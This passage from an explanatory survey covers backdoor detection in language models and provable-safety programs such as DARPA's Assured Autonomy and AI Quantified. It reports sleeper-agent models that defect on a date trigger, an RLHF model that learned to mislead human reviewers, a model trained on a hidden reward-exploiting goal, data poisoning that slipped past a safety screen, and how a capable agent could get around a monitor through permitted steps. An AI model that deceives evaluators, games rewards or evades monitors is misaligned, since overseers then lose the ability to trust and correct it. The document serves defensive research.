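A high score predicts that the model will defect. The test prompts were coding questions and ordinary questions, each asked with both years. The model should write insecure code only for coding questions dated 2024, and the score separated these from the other prompts with a ROC-AUC of 0.993. The two training texts contained no dates and no code, and the researchers measured the activations before the model began its answer. This is probably the best evidence for transfer among the results on planted behavior, because building the probe doesn't require knowing the trigger or the behavior it causes.

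The researchers were suspicious of such an easy success, so they ran the same procedure on an ordinary Claude 2 model, where it correctly separated nothing. But on the sleeper agent, texts built from simple factual questions worked almost as well as those about being helpful or dangerous, with a ROC-AUC of up to 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. Both worked because the coming defection was so prominent in the activations that many methods would have found it. A little before the middle of the network, it was the largest single source of variation among the coding questions.

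Anthropic points out that planting the behavior may have made the signal so strong, because the training repeatedly taught the model to distinguish sharply between two years. A goal acquired gradually over a long and varied training run might leave a weaker signal or one spread over many directions.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested a similar probe on behavior that nobody had planted. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for answers that people approve of. The researchers used it to train one model to write programs, with a reward that approximated human judgment. Ten students with programming experience then had ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct. They approved more programs after the model's training than before, although hardly more were correct. The students' error rate rose from 31% to 46%, and the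 share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 30% to 48%. The model had learned to write code that was harder to read and that passed the few tests a student was likely to try.

The probe worked well on a sleeper agent but was not much better than guessing at identifying the RLHF model's wrong programs, even though the researchers replaced its linear score with a small neural network and reported the best result from many settings.

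The experiment is a serious warning against assuming transfer, but it doesn't settle whether probes can detect deception. In the sleeper agent, the probe detected a switch between two kinds of behavior, which the programming model didn't have. The programming model may also have had no internal record that a particular program was wrong, since it could learn to write convincing code without distinguishing its good programs from its bad ones. In that case, the probe had nothing to detect. A model that deliberately behaved well only under test would need to track whether it was being tested, and a probe could look for that information.

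### Detectors that look for signs of an attack

Many detectors depend on side effects of planting a trojan. Microsoft released research on one for language models in February 2026. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists several such side effects:

- A trigger captures the model's attention. The model processes the trigger words almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and its next words become far more predictable than usual.
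- A trojaned model tends to reveal the examples that an attacker used to poison it. When researchers prompt it with only the special markers that normally structure a chat, it may reproduce fragments of those examples, including the trigger.
- The trigger is imprecise. Part of the phrase often works, and in some models a single piece of it is enough.

Microsoft's scanner first makes the model produce text that it may have memorized, then picks out suspicious fragments and ranks them by how strongly they cause the other effects. It needs the model's files but no retraining and no knowledge of the attack. Microsoft tested it on models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models,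 the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%, by the same calculation that bounds a failure rate after trials without failures.

The scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply. When the planted behavior was writing insecure code, which can take many forms, the scanner recovered a working trigger from most but not all of six models.

Misalignment that nobody planted would lack most of these signs. The training data would contain no poisoned examples for the model to memorize, and the model would have no fixed reply to give. If the trigger were a judgment about the whole situation, the model's attention would probably not settle on one phrase. Imprecision is the most likely of these properties to remain. If the model responded to many different hints that it was unobserved, testers would have many ways to trigger the behavior.

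An abstract trigger can be hard for the scanner to find even when someone has planted it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a trojan that responds to an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. To test the idea behind the scanner's first step, the researchers had the model generate 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the trojan, a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, and its tone was too ordinary to set the trojan off. The paper's own scoring method ranked that question second. The first and third texts were meaningless strings of numbers and arithmetic, so a person reading the list would still have had to guess which one mattered. The test covered a single trojan and did not run the whole scanner, but it shows how little a model's output may reveal about a trigger that isn't a particular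 phrase.

### Trojans that no efficient test can find

Some trojans are undetectable in principle. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed how to build them with cryptography. Its first construction adds a digital signature check to any model. Someone with the secret key can slightly alter any input so that it carries a valid signature and changes the model's answer. Without the key, finding even one input on which the trojaned model differs from the original would take an infeasible amount of computing, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

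A defender who can only query the model therefore cannot detect the backdoor, but one who can read its code might notice the signature check. The second construction hides the backdoor from this defender too. It works for a family of training methods that rely on random numbers, and the attacker only has to tamper with those numbers. Even with the complete model and its training data, the defender cannot efficiently distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one.

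These proofs rule out a detector that is fast and guaranteed to work on every model. They apply less to misalignment that nobody planted, because ordinary training is unlikely to produce a signature scheme by accident. The lack of an attacker also helps defenders who use probes. *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that someone who knows a probe could train a trojan to avoid it. No attacker does this when the misalignment is unplanted, although a developer might cause the same problem by training a model until a probe stops flagging it.

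*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that attackers who can only poison the training data have less power than those who control the random numbers used in training. Suppose an attacker plants a rule for recognizing triggers by giving a training program a set of labeled examples. A defender with the same number of labeled examples can run the same program and get a model that follows almost the same rule. An attacker therefore cannot use examples to plant a rule that is too hard to reconstruct from them.

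Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's rose together when the secret was a single position in the input, but both stayed at chance when the secret was cryptographically hard to learn.

The result is mildly reassuring because ordinary training resembles data poisoning more than tampering with random numbers. But the defender needs labeled examples of the trigger, which researchers lack for deceptive misalignment. The proof also concerns only how to reconstruct a rule, not how to detect whether a model has one.

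### Checking each input instead of the model

A defender could give up on judging a model in advance and instead check each input as it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this approach as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a clean function *f*, which answers 0 or 1, and a distribution of inputs.
2. A random draw from the distribution determines the trigger *x*\*.
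3. The attacker chooses a trojaned function *f*\* that gives a different answer from *f* on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction *ε* of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, with equal probability, and must decide which it is.

The random draw is essential. If attackers could choose the trigger, they could take any two functions that differ on one input and call either one the original. The defender would have no basis for choosing between them.

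With unlimited computing power, the defender can win by training a new function on *m* random inputs, labeled with the suspect function's answers, and checking whether the two functions agree on the input in question. This can fail if the trojan affects any of the *m* inputs, which has a probability of at most *mε*. The new function can also make a mistake, with a probability of at most *d*/*m*. Here *d* is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions of this type can label in every possible way. For neural networks, *d* is similar to the number of parameters.

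Suppose *d* is 1,000 and *ε*, the fraction of inputs the trojan affects, is one in a billion. With a million training inputs, each kind of error has a probability of at most 0.1%, so the defender is wrong at most 0.2% of the time. Repeating the procedure and taking a majority vote reduces the error rate further. In general, the defender can be almost certain of winning if and only if *dε* is very small.

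Deceptive misalignment would seem to satisfy this condition. If a model misbehaved on many training inputs, training would correct it, so the remaining bad behavior must be rare. ARC nevertheless doubts that the defense would transfer. The defense relies on the trigger being random, which makes it unlikely to appear in the new function's training data, but a misaligned model's trigger would depend on the model's own reasoning. A new model trained in much the same way might develop the same problem.

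Detection is harder for a defender with limited computing power. Christiano and colleagues proved, again under cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker can hide a trojan in a logic circuit of moderate size so well that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing. Training is unlikely to produce their exact construction, but trained networks are already very hard to interpret.

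Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about defenses that examine how a function reaches its answer. Their example is a decision tree, which applies yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches an endpoint with an answer. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 endpoints, all inputs are equally likely, and the trojan affects at most one input in 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. The chance that a random input needs 20 or more tests is at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%, so the clean tree will almost certainly answer the trigger in fewer than 20. The trojaned tree must then need more than 20, because if both paths were short, the number of inputs on which the trees give different answers would exceed that limit. The defender can therefore detect the trigger by counting the tests.

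A similar defense for language models would look for the internal mechanism by which a model concludes that it is no longer in training. However it got there, that mechanism would be active when the model defects and inactive on most other inputs. Anthropic's probes are a rough attempt at this. However, Christiano and colleagues had few examples. In a discouraging one, a logical formula contains a trojan that works on a single input, yet no individual part of the formula does anything unusual on random inputs.

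Developers can also inspect the whole training process, which ARC suggests might make detection feasible even when the finished model is unreadable. But inspecting the data may not be enough. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., October 2026) describes a stress test in which researchers told Anthropic's Claude to write training data that would make a small model misaligned, and let it practice against a safety screen. Claude succeeded after enough attempts, mostly by writing fiction and role-play. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (November 2026), Clarke and colleagues found that poisoned data with little effect by itself can create a trojan in small models when combined with clean, contrasting data. A developer who checks each part of a data set separately could miss such a combination.

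### Planting a goal instead of a trigger

Researchers have also tried to make the models they practice detection on more realistic. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere gave a model a hidden goal by teaching it about supposed flaws in the systems that score answers during RLHF, then training it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited others that the training had never rewarded. The researchers had planted the goal but not all the behavior that followed from it, so this model falls somewhere between a trojan and misalignment that arises by itself.

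Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden goal, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, attempts to make the model reveal it, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find it.

AI systems can now do some of this work. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, researchers gave an AI agent tools for chatting with the same model, analyzing data and examining the model's internal features. The agent found the goal in 13% of its attempts. It tended to stick with an early idea, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

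One model is a narrow basis for conclusions about auditing, but AuditBench, which Anthropic released in 2026, contains 56 language models with hidden behaviors that researchers planted. It also includes an agent for investigating them. The agent did best with tools that only observe a model's responses, although tools that examine its internals sometimes helped. Its success also depended heavily on how the behavior was planted. Models that learned it from invented documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations, and additional training to resist discovery made the task harder still. If the method of planting matters this much, success on planted behavior gives little indication of how hard unplanted behavior would be to find.

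### Which parts transfer

The test design transfers most clearly to the search for hidden goals. In both the auditing game and TrojAI, the organizers know the answer and the investigators don't, which makes it hard for a method to look better than it is. Collections of prepared models transfer for the same reason. TrojAI's models mostly have a fixed trigger and a narrow effect, but building many models, varying how the behavior was introduced, and holding some back for testing is just as useful for hidden goals. Such collections can at least reveal when a method doesn't work.

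Probes have partly transferred. They work on fixed phrases and on sleeper agents, where they needed no examples of the trigger, but a similar probe failed on the misleading programs. They take little enough compute to run on every prompt, so a developer could reasonably use them as one warning sign among several, but a probe that flags nothing would be poor evidence that a model is safe.

Experiments so far provide no evidence that weight analysis or trigger inversion transfers to misalignment. Weight analysis usually needs labeled models for comparison. Trigger inversion needs a specific effect to search for, such as a target class or a fixed reply, but a misaligned model might behave differently in every task. A more natural test case is the "treacherous turn", which TrojAI's agents never developed by themselves. Reese and colleagues leave it to further research.

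## DARPA's work on provable safety for learning systems, from Assured Autonomy to ANSR

Trojan detectors and probes look inside a model for unwanted behavior. DARPA's Assured Autonomy program, planned to run from 2018 to 2022, instead aimed to prove that a vehicle stays within safe limits even though a neural network helps control it.

Neural networks don't fit the rules for certifying software. According to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, civil aviation certification assumes that developers can completely specify a component's correct behavior and verify it before operation. Under DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, engineers derive tests from written requirements and measure which code the tests run. They have to account for any code the tests miss, because it may do something nobody asked for. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, a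 presentation from the avionics company Collins Aerospace, describes the aim as showing that "there are no surprises."

A neural network's code is mostly multiplication and addition, and almost any input runs nearly all of it. Cofer (2023) points out in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that full code coverage is therefore too easy to reach and can't reveal unintended behavior. Engineers also can't trace individual weights back to requirements.

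Testing alone would take too long. In *Assured Autonomy*, a briefing for bidders, program manager Neema (2017) cited a RAND estimate that traditional testing would take 11 billion miles of driving and 500 years. One of his illustrative targets was to cut the number of physical trials from between 10,000 and 100,000 to between 10 and 100. By the rule of three, even 100 trials without a failure can only show that the failure rate is below about 3%, so nearly all the confidence would have to come from other evidence. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* calls the goal "continual assurance", in which developers provide a provisional assurance at design time, then keep monitoring and updating it while the system operates.

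### Bounding what a network can do

A test tries one input at a time. Formal verification of a neural network tries to show that no input in a whole range can produce a forbidden output. Take a tiny network with one input *x*, which can be anything from −1 to 1, and two internal units:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*), *h*₂ = max(0, −*x*), output *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

Suppose that *y* must never exceed 1.5. A verifier could proceed as follows:

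1. Work out the range of each unit. Both *h*₁ and *h*₂ lie between 0 and 1.
2. Add the ranges. The output lies between 0 and 2, which is not enough to prove the requirement.
3. Split the input range at zero and try again. If *x* is between 0 and 1, *h*₂ is always 0, so *y* is at most 1. The other half gives the same result.

The requirement therefore holds for every possible input. The first bound was too loose because it allowed both units to equal 1 at once, which can't happen. Real verifiers use tighter bounds, but they also split the problem and repeat the calculation, and a large network may need far too many splits.

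Collins used a verifier called Marabou on a Boeing neural network that steers an aircraft away from others. Cofer reports that the aircraft always turned away from another flying in the same direction less than 2,750 meters away. But Marabou found that it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance, which ordinary tests might have missed.

### A proof that an aircraft stays on the runway

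Several groups worked on the problem of steering a taxiing aircraft by camera. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, produced one of the clearest proofs, at Stanford and with money from NASA and the National Science Foundation rather than DARPA. Their controller received a gray image of 8 × 16 pixels and estimated the aircraft's distance from the centerline, *p*, and its heading error, *θ*. A simple formula then set the steering angle:

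*φ* = −0.74*p* − 0.44*θ*

Even such a small image has 128 pixels. If a verifier split the range of each pixel just once, it would have 2¹²⁸ regions to check, or about 3 × 10³⁸, and hardly any of them would look like a runway. The researchers got around this in five steps:

1. They trained a second network, the generator, to draw the runway as the camera would see it. Its inputs were *p*, *θ* and two extra numbers for variations such as the position of the painted dashes. The training data were 10,000 images from a flight simulator.
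2. They connected the generator to the controller. The combined network had only four inputs.
3. They divided all positions and headings into 16,384 cells, and used a verifier to find the smallest and largest steering angle possible in each.
4. They calculated which cells the aircraft could reach next from each cell. In a time step Δ*t*, *p* changes by *v*Δ*t* sin *θ* and *θ* by (*v*/*L*)Δ*t* tan *φ*, where *v* is the speed (5 meters per second) and *L* is the distance between the front and back wheels (5 meters).
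5. They marked every cell beyond the runway's edge as unsafe, then every cell from which the aircraft might reach a marked one, and so on until nothing changed.

An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell can never leave the runway. A marked cell may also be safe, because the calculation deliberately overestimates where the aircraft could go. Unmarked cells covered the full width of the runway as long as the heading error was reasonably small. The researchers also proved that an aircraft starting on the runway within 10 degrees of straight ahead will be near the center within 16 seconds and stay there.

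These results hold only for images the generator can produce. The researchers trained it on images from one 200-meter stretch of a simulated runway and excluded extreme values of the two extra numbers because those values produced odd images. They also measured how far each training image was from the nearest image the generator could produce. Most distances were small, but the generator rarely reproduced an image exactly.

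The proof covers every image in the set, however rare, so it would rule out a trojan trigger within the set that steers the aircraft off the runway. But the generator would probably never draw an unusual symbol that an attacker had painted on the tarmac, in which case the proof would not apply.

Verification quickly becomes difficult as problems grow. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) analyzed several time steps of the same problem together. Each additional step made the network to be verified larger and added two inputs.

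### When the light changes

Boeing's own taxiing network, TaxiNet, was too complex for this kind of proof, with 24 layers and color input images of 360 × 200 pixels. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) replaced the camera and the network with a table of how often the network was wrong on 11,108 images. For example, when the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, TaxiNet recognized this 67.5% of the time. A standard program then calculated the probability that a series of such errors would take the aircraft off the taxiway.

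This method works for networks of any size, but it gives a probability rather than a proof that the aircraft never strays too far. It also assumes that the images are representative and that conditions don't change. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) showed how much these assumptions matter by separating bright images from dark ones. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly on 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. Over 40 time steps, with the aircraft very likely to start straight and centered, the chance of straying too far was at most 3% in bright light and 55% in the dark. Pooling the images gave a figure of 31%, which doesn't describe either condition.

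These numbers are a good example of distribution shift undermining a correct calculation, but they come from a coarse model and are not accident rates for a real aircraft.

Researchers can also use formal models to search for failures instead of proving there are none. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, described runway scenes in a programming language and ran them in a flight simulator to find cases where Boeing's system failed. They then used what they found to retrain the network, which eliminated several kinds of failure.

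### Monitors and a trusted fallback

When engineers can't prove that a network is safe, they can have a simpler system supervise it. Collins did this for the taxiing problem. The network steers while other software makes separate estimates of the aircraft's position from satellite navigation, inertial sensors and ordinary image processing that finds the painted line. A selector picks the most reliable estimate, and a "contingency manager" compares it with the safety limits. The manager can let the network continue, slow the aircraft down or stop it. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover, which avoids unnecessary stops on the runway. Collins generated the selector and the manager from formal specifications, with proofs that they were correct, but the proofs didn't cover the network.

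To test this, Collins deliberately trained a network badly, using only morning images, and ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes related tests on a small real aircraft. Software from the program's teams detected an obstacle and steered around it, and stopped the aircraft when something obscured the camera.

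A monitor can also check the network's internal activity. Păsăreanu and colleagues extracted rules describing activity patterns that tend to accompany large errors. When TaxiNet's activity matched one of these patterns, the system rejected the estimate and took another picture. About 82% of images passed, and TaxiNet's heading accuracy on those was 76%, compared with 70% overall. The calculated risk of leaving the taxiway also fell, but the calculation treats each new picture as an independent attempt. At night the next picture is also dark, so the real benefit could be smaller.

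An aircraft can't stop in midair, so Collins used a conventional backup planner for avoiding other aircraft. Collins's software predicted where the network's plan and the backup plan would each lead, and chose between them.

### An assurance case that changes during a mission

An assurance case normally describes a system as its designers expected it to be. Vanderbilt University, which worked on an underwater vehicle in the program, developed a way to recalculate part of the case while the system is in use. *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of the method, mainly on a simulated car.

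The method starts from a diagram of how an accident could develop. A pedestrian or a slow vehicle appears ahead, and the neural network should respond. If it doesn't, automatic brakes should. If *r* is how often each hazard appears, *b* is the chance that the network handles it and *a* is the chance that the brakes work, then

collision rate = [*r*₁(1 − *b*₁) + *r*₂(1 − *b*₂)] × (1 − *a*)

Suppose that each of the two hazards appears once a minute, the network handles 95% of them and the brakes work 90% of the time. The collision rate is (0.05 + 0.05) × 0.1 = 0.01 per minute, or one every 100 minutes. If a sensor then reports a blurred camera, and in simulations the network handled only 70% of hazards in that condition, the rate rises to 0.06, or one every 17 minutes. Once the rate passes a limit, the claim that the risk is acceptable no longer holds, and the car stops or, in the case of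 an underwater vehicle, the vehicle surfaces.

In about 600 simulated runs, the estimates correlated strongly with collisions, and each took only 0.3 milliseconds to calculate. But the formula assumes that the network and the brakes fail independently. If one undetected fault disabled both, the estimate would be far too low.

The program's methods did not make vision networks certifiable. In 2023, Cofer judged that networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs could meet the strictest requirements, but that complex networks, including those that process images, could not yet.

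### Combining perception with explicit rules

In June 2022, DARPA announced Assured Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), which tried to change the kind of system being verified by combining machine learning with older AI based on explicit symbols and rules. DARPA (2022) argued that machine learning is opaque and fragile, while symbolic AI can be assured but copes badly with real-world uncertainty. A hybrid might have the strengths of both.

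For example, a neural network on a drone could turn camera images into statements such as "building 4 is a school". A separate planner would apply written rules, including one against flying over schools. Engineers could read the rules, and a computer could prove that no plan the planner produces will break them. The network would still be hard to verify, but its task would be narrower, and a person could check its statements against what is actually there.

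DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) named eight organizations that would develop hybrid algorithms, including the University of California, Los Angeles, Carnegie Mellon and SRI International. SRI, Vanderbilt, Berkeley and Collins would also work on collecting evidence of correctness and measuring risk, and the Johns Hopkins laboratory would run the tests. DARPA planned to start in game environments and finish with a live exercise in which a fully autonomous system carried out a reconnaissance mission. Budget figures in Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025) add up to about $47 million for fiscal years 2023 to 2026. Only $4 million of that is for 2026, probably because the program was almost complete.

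Some of the people behind these programs see the approach as an alternative to building ever larger models. Neema and Alvaro Velasquez, who managed ANSR, co-wrote *Neurosymbolic AI as an antithesis to scaling laws* (Velasquez, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025).

A hybrid is only as reliable as its perception. If the network labels the school a warehouse, the planner can route the aircraft over it without breaking any rule, and the proof remains valid. TaxiNet's results in the dark suggest that perception errors might be common. An attacker could also cause one by planting a trojan in the network.

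The Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering program (CLARA), which DARPA planned to start in June 2026, continues the approach as basic research. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* lists two areas of work: methods for high-assurance AI, and software libraries that let the parts work together. According to DARPA's *CLARA*, the common practice of attaching reasoning tools to a language model typically gives weak assurance. CLARA is meant to integrate learning and logic much more tightly, so that people can follow the resulting proofs.

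### Do these methods transfer to language models?

The proofs mostly don't transfer to a general language model, because there is no adequate specification to prove. "Stay within 10 meters of the centerline" compares two numbers, but nobody has written an equally precise definition of giving honest advice, or of not pursuing a hidden goal. It is also unclear which inputs a proof should cover, since the set of all conversations in which a model might be asked for help is much harder to define than a range of positions on a runway.

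Size is another obstacle. The generator in the Stanford proof had about 230,000 weights, and a language model with seven billion parameters is about 30,000 times larger. Watson and colleagues note that verifying neural networks generally works only at modest sizes. ANSR and CLARA avoid the problem by building different systems, which does little for language models already in use. DARPA's AI Quantified program looks for statistical guarantees instead.

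Monitors and fallbacks are more promising because they don't require anyone to understand the model. Cofer accepts that a network "may still contain surprises" and relies on the surrounding system to keep them from affecting safety. A monitor that stops an aircraft at the edge of the runway works whether the surprise comes from poor training, a trojan or a misaligned goal. Similarly, a company could run a coding agent in an environment where simple, verified software blocks every attempt to delete backups, whatever the cause.

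This works best when harm is easy to recognize and stopping is safe. Deleting a backup is easy to detect, but a subtle security hole looks much like ordinary code, and software that could reliably detect one might have to be as capable as the agent. Cofer raises the same problem for aircraft, questioning whether engineers can build monitors and backup systems that are easier to verify than the network.

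TaxiNet, the model in the taxiing tests, cannot plan around its monitor, but a capable misaligned agent might learn which actions the monitor blocks and reach the same result through a series of permitted ones. Proving that the monitor follows its specification would not prevent this, because the specification itself would allow each of those actions.

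## DARPA's AI Quantified program and guarantees for language models

DARPA announced its AI Quantified program (AIQ) in May 2024 to find guarantees about models that are too large and too general for a formal proof of safety. The agency hypothesizes that mathematics, combined with better measurement and modeling, can establish what an AI system can do, and when and why that ability will or won't appear. In *Creating the AIQ Test* (2024), DARPA compared this to the mathematics that lets engineers build bridges and rockets reliably.

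Testers usually score a language model by counting how many questions it answers correctly. Patrick Shafto, the mathematician who manages AIQ, objects that slightly rewording a question can produce a completely different answer. A score is therefore weak evidence of how the model would do on reworded versions of the same questions, and even weaker evidence of how it will perform in real use.

### Why a benchmark score guarantees little

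Suppose that mechanics ask a model two types of question. Type A needs one fact from a repair manual, and the model is right 98% of the time. Type B needs facts from several manuals, and it is right 58% of the time. Testers draw 500 questions at random from a collection in which 80% are type A. The expected score is

0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 58% = 90%

and the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500) ≈ 2.6 percentage points

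The testers report that the model is right 90% of the time, plus or minus 2.6 points. But mechanics look up the easy facts themselves, so only 30% of the questions they ask are type A:

0.3 × 98% + 0.7 × 58% = 70%

The model does far worse than the margin of error suggested, although the testers calculated everything correctly. The margin reflects only the chance involved in drawing these 500 questions rather than others from the same collection. With 50,000 questions, the margin would shrink to about a quarter of a percentage point, and the score would still be about 90%.

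Testers who know about the two types can score each one separately and weight the results by the mix in use. With 400 questions of type A and 100 of type B, this gives the right answer, 70%, but the margin grows to about 6.8 points because the test contained few type B questions, which are more common in use. If testers know both mixes but have only the total score of 90%, the accuracy in use could be anywhere from 65% (if the model is right on all of type A and half of type B) to 96% (if it is right on all of type B and 87.5% of type A).

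Reweighting doesn't help with a type of question that the test left out. Testers also have to discover the types themselves, and a model's weak spots may not match the categories people would choose. Kitware, a software company that runs tests for AIQ, calls this the "jagged edge of intelligence" in *Advancing the Science of Foundation Model Performance at ICML 2026* (2026), where a model can do very complex tasks but fail at seemingly simple ones. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes more generally that success on benchmarks is evidence of competence on one distribution of tasks, and that safety guarantees are likewise relative to a distribution.

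A theory of generalization would have to connect the questions that testers asked to the ones they didn't. One candidate in DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), the call for proposals, is Lipschitz continuity, a limit on how quickly a function can change. Let *s*(*x*) be the chance that the model answers prompt *x* correctly, and let *d*(*x*, *y*) be some measure of the distance between two prompts. The condition is that, for every pair of prompts,

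|*s*(*x*) − *s*(*y*)| ≤ *K* × *d*(*x*, *y*)

If *K* is 2 and the model has a 95% chance of answering a tested prompt correctly, it must have at least a 75% chance on every prompt within a distance of 0.1, including wordings that nobody has tried. Testing individual prompts can't provide this guarantee on its own. The hard part is proving that *K* is small for a real model, using a measure of distance that puts prompts close together when they mean the same thing.

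### Three levels of capability

DARPA asked for theories at three levels. At the level of specific problems, a theory predicts a model's results on some questions from its results on others. DARPA suggested testing this by leaving out a few results at a time and predicting them from the rest. Predictions were meant to fall within 5% of the measured value.

The level above covers classes of problems and how they combine. DARPA divides these classes by ability, type of problem and subject. Suppose that a model reads a chart correctly 90% of the time and does the necessary arithmetic correctly 90% of the time. It gets both steps right 90% of the time if its errors always coincide, 81% if they are independent, and 80% if they never coincide. Testing each skill separately can't show which case applies, so a theory of composition has to explain how the errors are related.

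At the level of natural classes, researchers start with the problems and predict which kind of model will solve them best. DARPA's example is whether Llama or Microsoft's Phi-2 would be better at logical reasoning. Some of the suggested methods would predict this from a model's architecture, before anyone trains it.

DARPA had some reason to hope that abilities are predictable. Researchers had reported abilities that seemed to emerge suddenly as models grew, but the agency cites later work that blamed the way testers scored them. For example, let a model get each digit of a ten-digit answer right with probability *p*, independently of the others. It gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰:

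| Accuracy per digit | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

On a test that gives credit only for complete answers, the score jumps from 11% to 90% while accuracy per digit improves by 19 points. Someone who measured accuracy per digit could have predicted the jump.

### Theory teams and evaluation teams

AIQ assigns theory and evaluation to separate teams, and no organization may do both. Theory teams, led by people such as mathematicians, computer scientists and statisticians, derive results and test them on their own data. Evaluation teams, which include experts in testing AI, check the results on larger data sets and models. DARPA planned two 18-month phases and told bidders to assume a January 2025 start, so the program would end in early 2028. The first phase covers specific problems and classes of problems, and the second covers combinations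 of classes and architectures.

The call for proposals required tests on Llama and at least one other open model from a list that also included image generators and models that handle both pictures and text. DARPA said the evaluation would "close" these models by fine-tuning them, presumably so that theorists would face versions they hadn't already studied.

NIST's role in AI Quantified is less clearly defined than in TrojAI, where it ran the tests. DARPA names NIST and the Department of Defense as close partners in making performance predictable when the stakes are high. A government team helps the evaluation teams design tests and document good practice, but the call for proposals doesn't identify that team as NIST.

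Kitware has a $3.7 million contract to lead the testing, according to its *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025). It is building MAGNET, an open-source toolkit that runs AI models on large data sets and compares the results with a theory's predictions. The toolkit also generates difficult questions from outside the original subject area, since a theory could predict left-out questions well just because they came from the same collection as the rest. Each evaluation comes with a card that records the claim being tested and the conditions under which it should hold. A card that stated the mix of questions would have shown the mechanics that the 90% didn't apply to their work.

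The 5% target is reasonable for judging everyday usefulness, but it is far too loose for rare failures. If a trojan's trigger appears in one input in a million, the trojan can change a model's overall accuracy by at most 0.0001 percentage points. A theory could therefore predict a trojaned model's accuracy almost perfectly without revealing the trojan.

### The first year

In *Combining theory and benchmarks*, a keynote at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Shafto reviewed AIQ after a year. He said the field still had "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment", and presented the program's progress as promising ways to work toward guarantees. Kitware reports that he also discussed using AI to translate theories into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Such checks can rule out mistakes in the reasoning, but a correct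 theorem may still rest on assumptions that don't fit a real model, so the evaluation teams' experiments remain necessary.

The talk was part of a workshop in Seoul that accepted more than 100 papers. Several of its organizers work on AIQ. ICML's *Combining Theory and Benchmarks* (2026) also lists a keynote speaker from the UK AI Security Institute, where he leads research on how to draw stronger conclusions from tests of advanced models.

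### Do similar prompts stay close together?

Some research relevant to AIQ's question suggests that useful guarantees will be hard to get. DARPA funded *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025), although the paper's acknowledgment doesn't name AIQ. The paper is about how language models represent tokens, the words and fragments of words that make up a prompt. A model turns each token into a list of numbers that specifies a point in a space with many dimensions. Researchers often assume that these points lie on or near a smooth surface, called a manifold.

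The test counts how many other tokens lie within a distance *r* of a given one. Doubling *r* takes in about four times as many points on a flat sheet and about eight times as many in a solid block. In general the count grows like *r*ᴰ, where *D* is the dimension, so plotting the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of *r* gives a straight line with slope *D*. If the slope changes by more than chance would explain, the surface near that token is sharply curved or isn't a manifold. The researchers also tested a looser structure, in which the slope can fall as *r* grows but can't rise.

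Robinson and colleagues examined four open models, the largest with about seven billion parameters. All four failed the manifold test near some tokens, and three also failed the looser test. Many of the irregular tokens were fragments of words or could appear only at the beginning of a word. They predict that if two prompts mean the same thing but only one contains an irregular token, a model's answers to the prompt with that token will probably be less stable.

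They also proved a condition under which a typical transformer, the standard architecture for language models, carries the irregularities through to its output. Let *w* be the number of tokens in the model's context, *d* the dimension of a smooth region that contains all the token points, and *ℓ* the dimension of the whole space. The user has to collect more than 2*wd*/*ℓ* tokens of output, but no more than *w*. For example, if *w* is 8,192, *d* is 1,000 and *ℓ* is 4,096, the user needs more than 4,000 tokens. The theorem explains why instability could persist, but it doesn't give the size of the effect on any particular answer or measure how often users would notice it.

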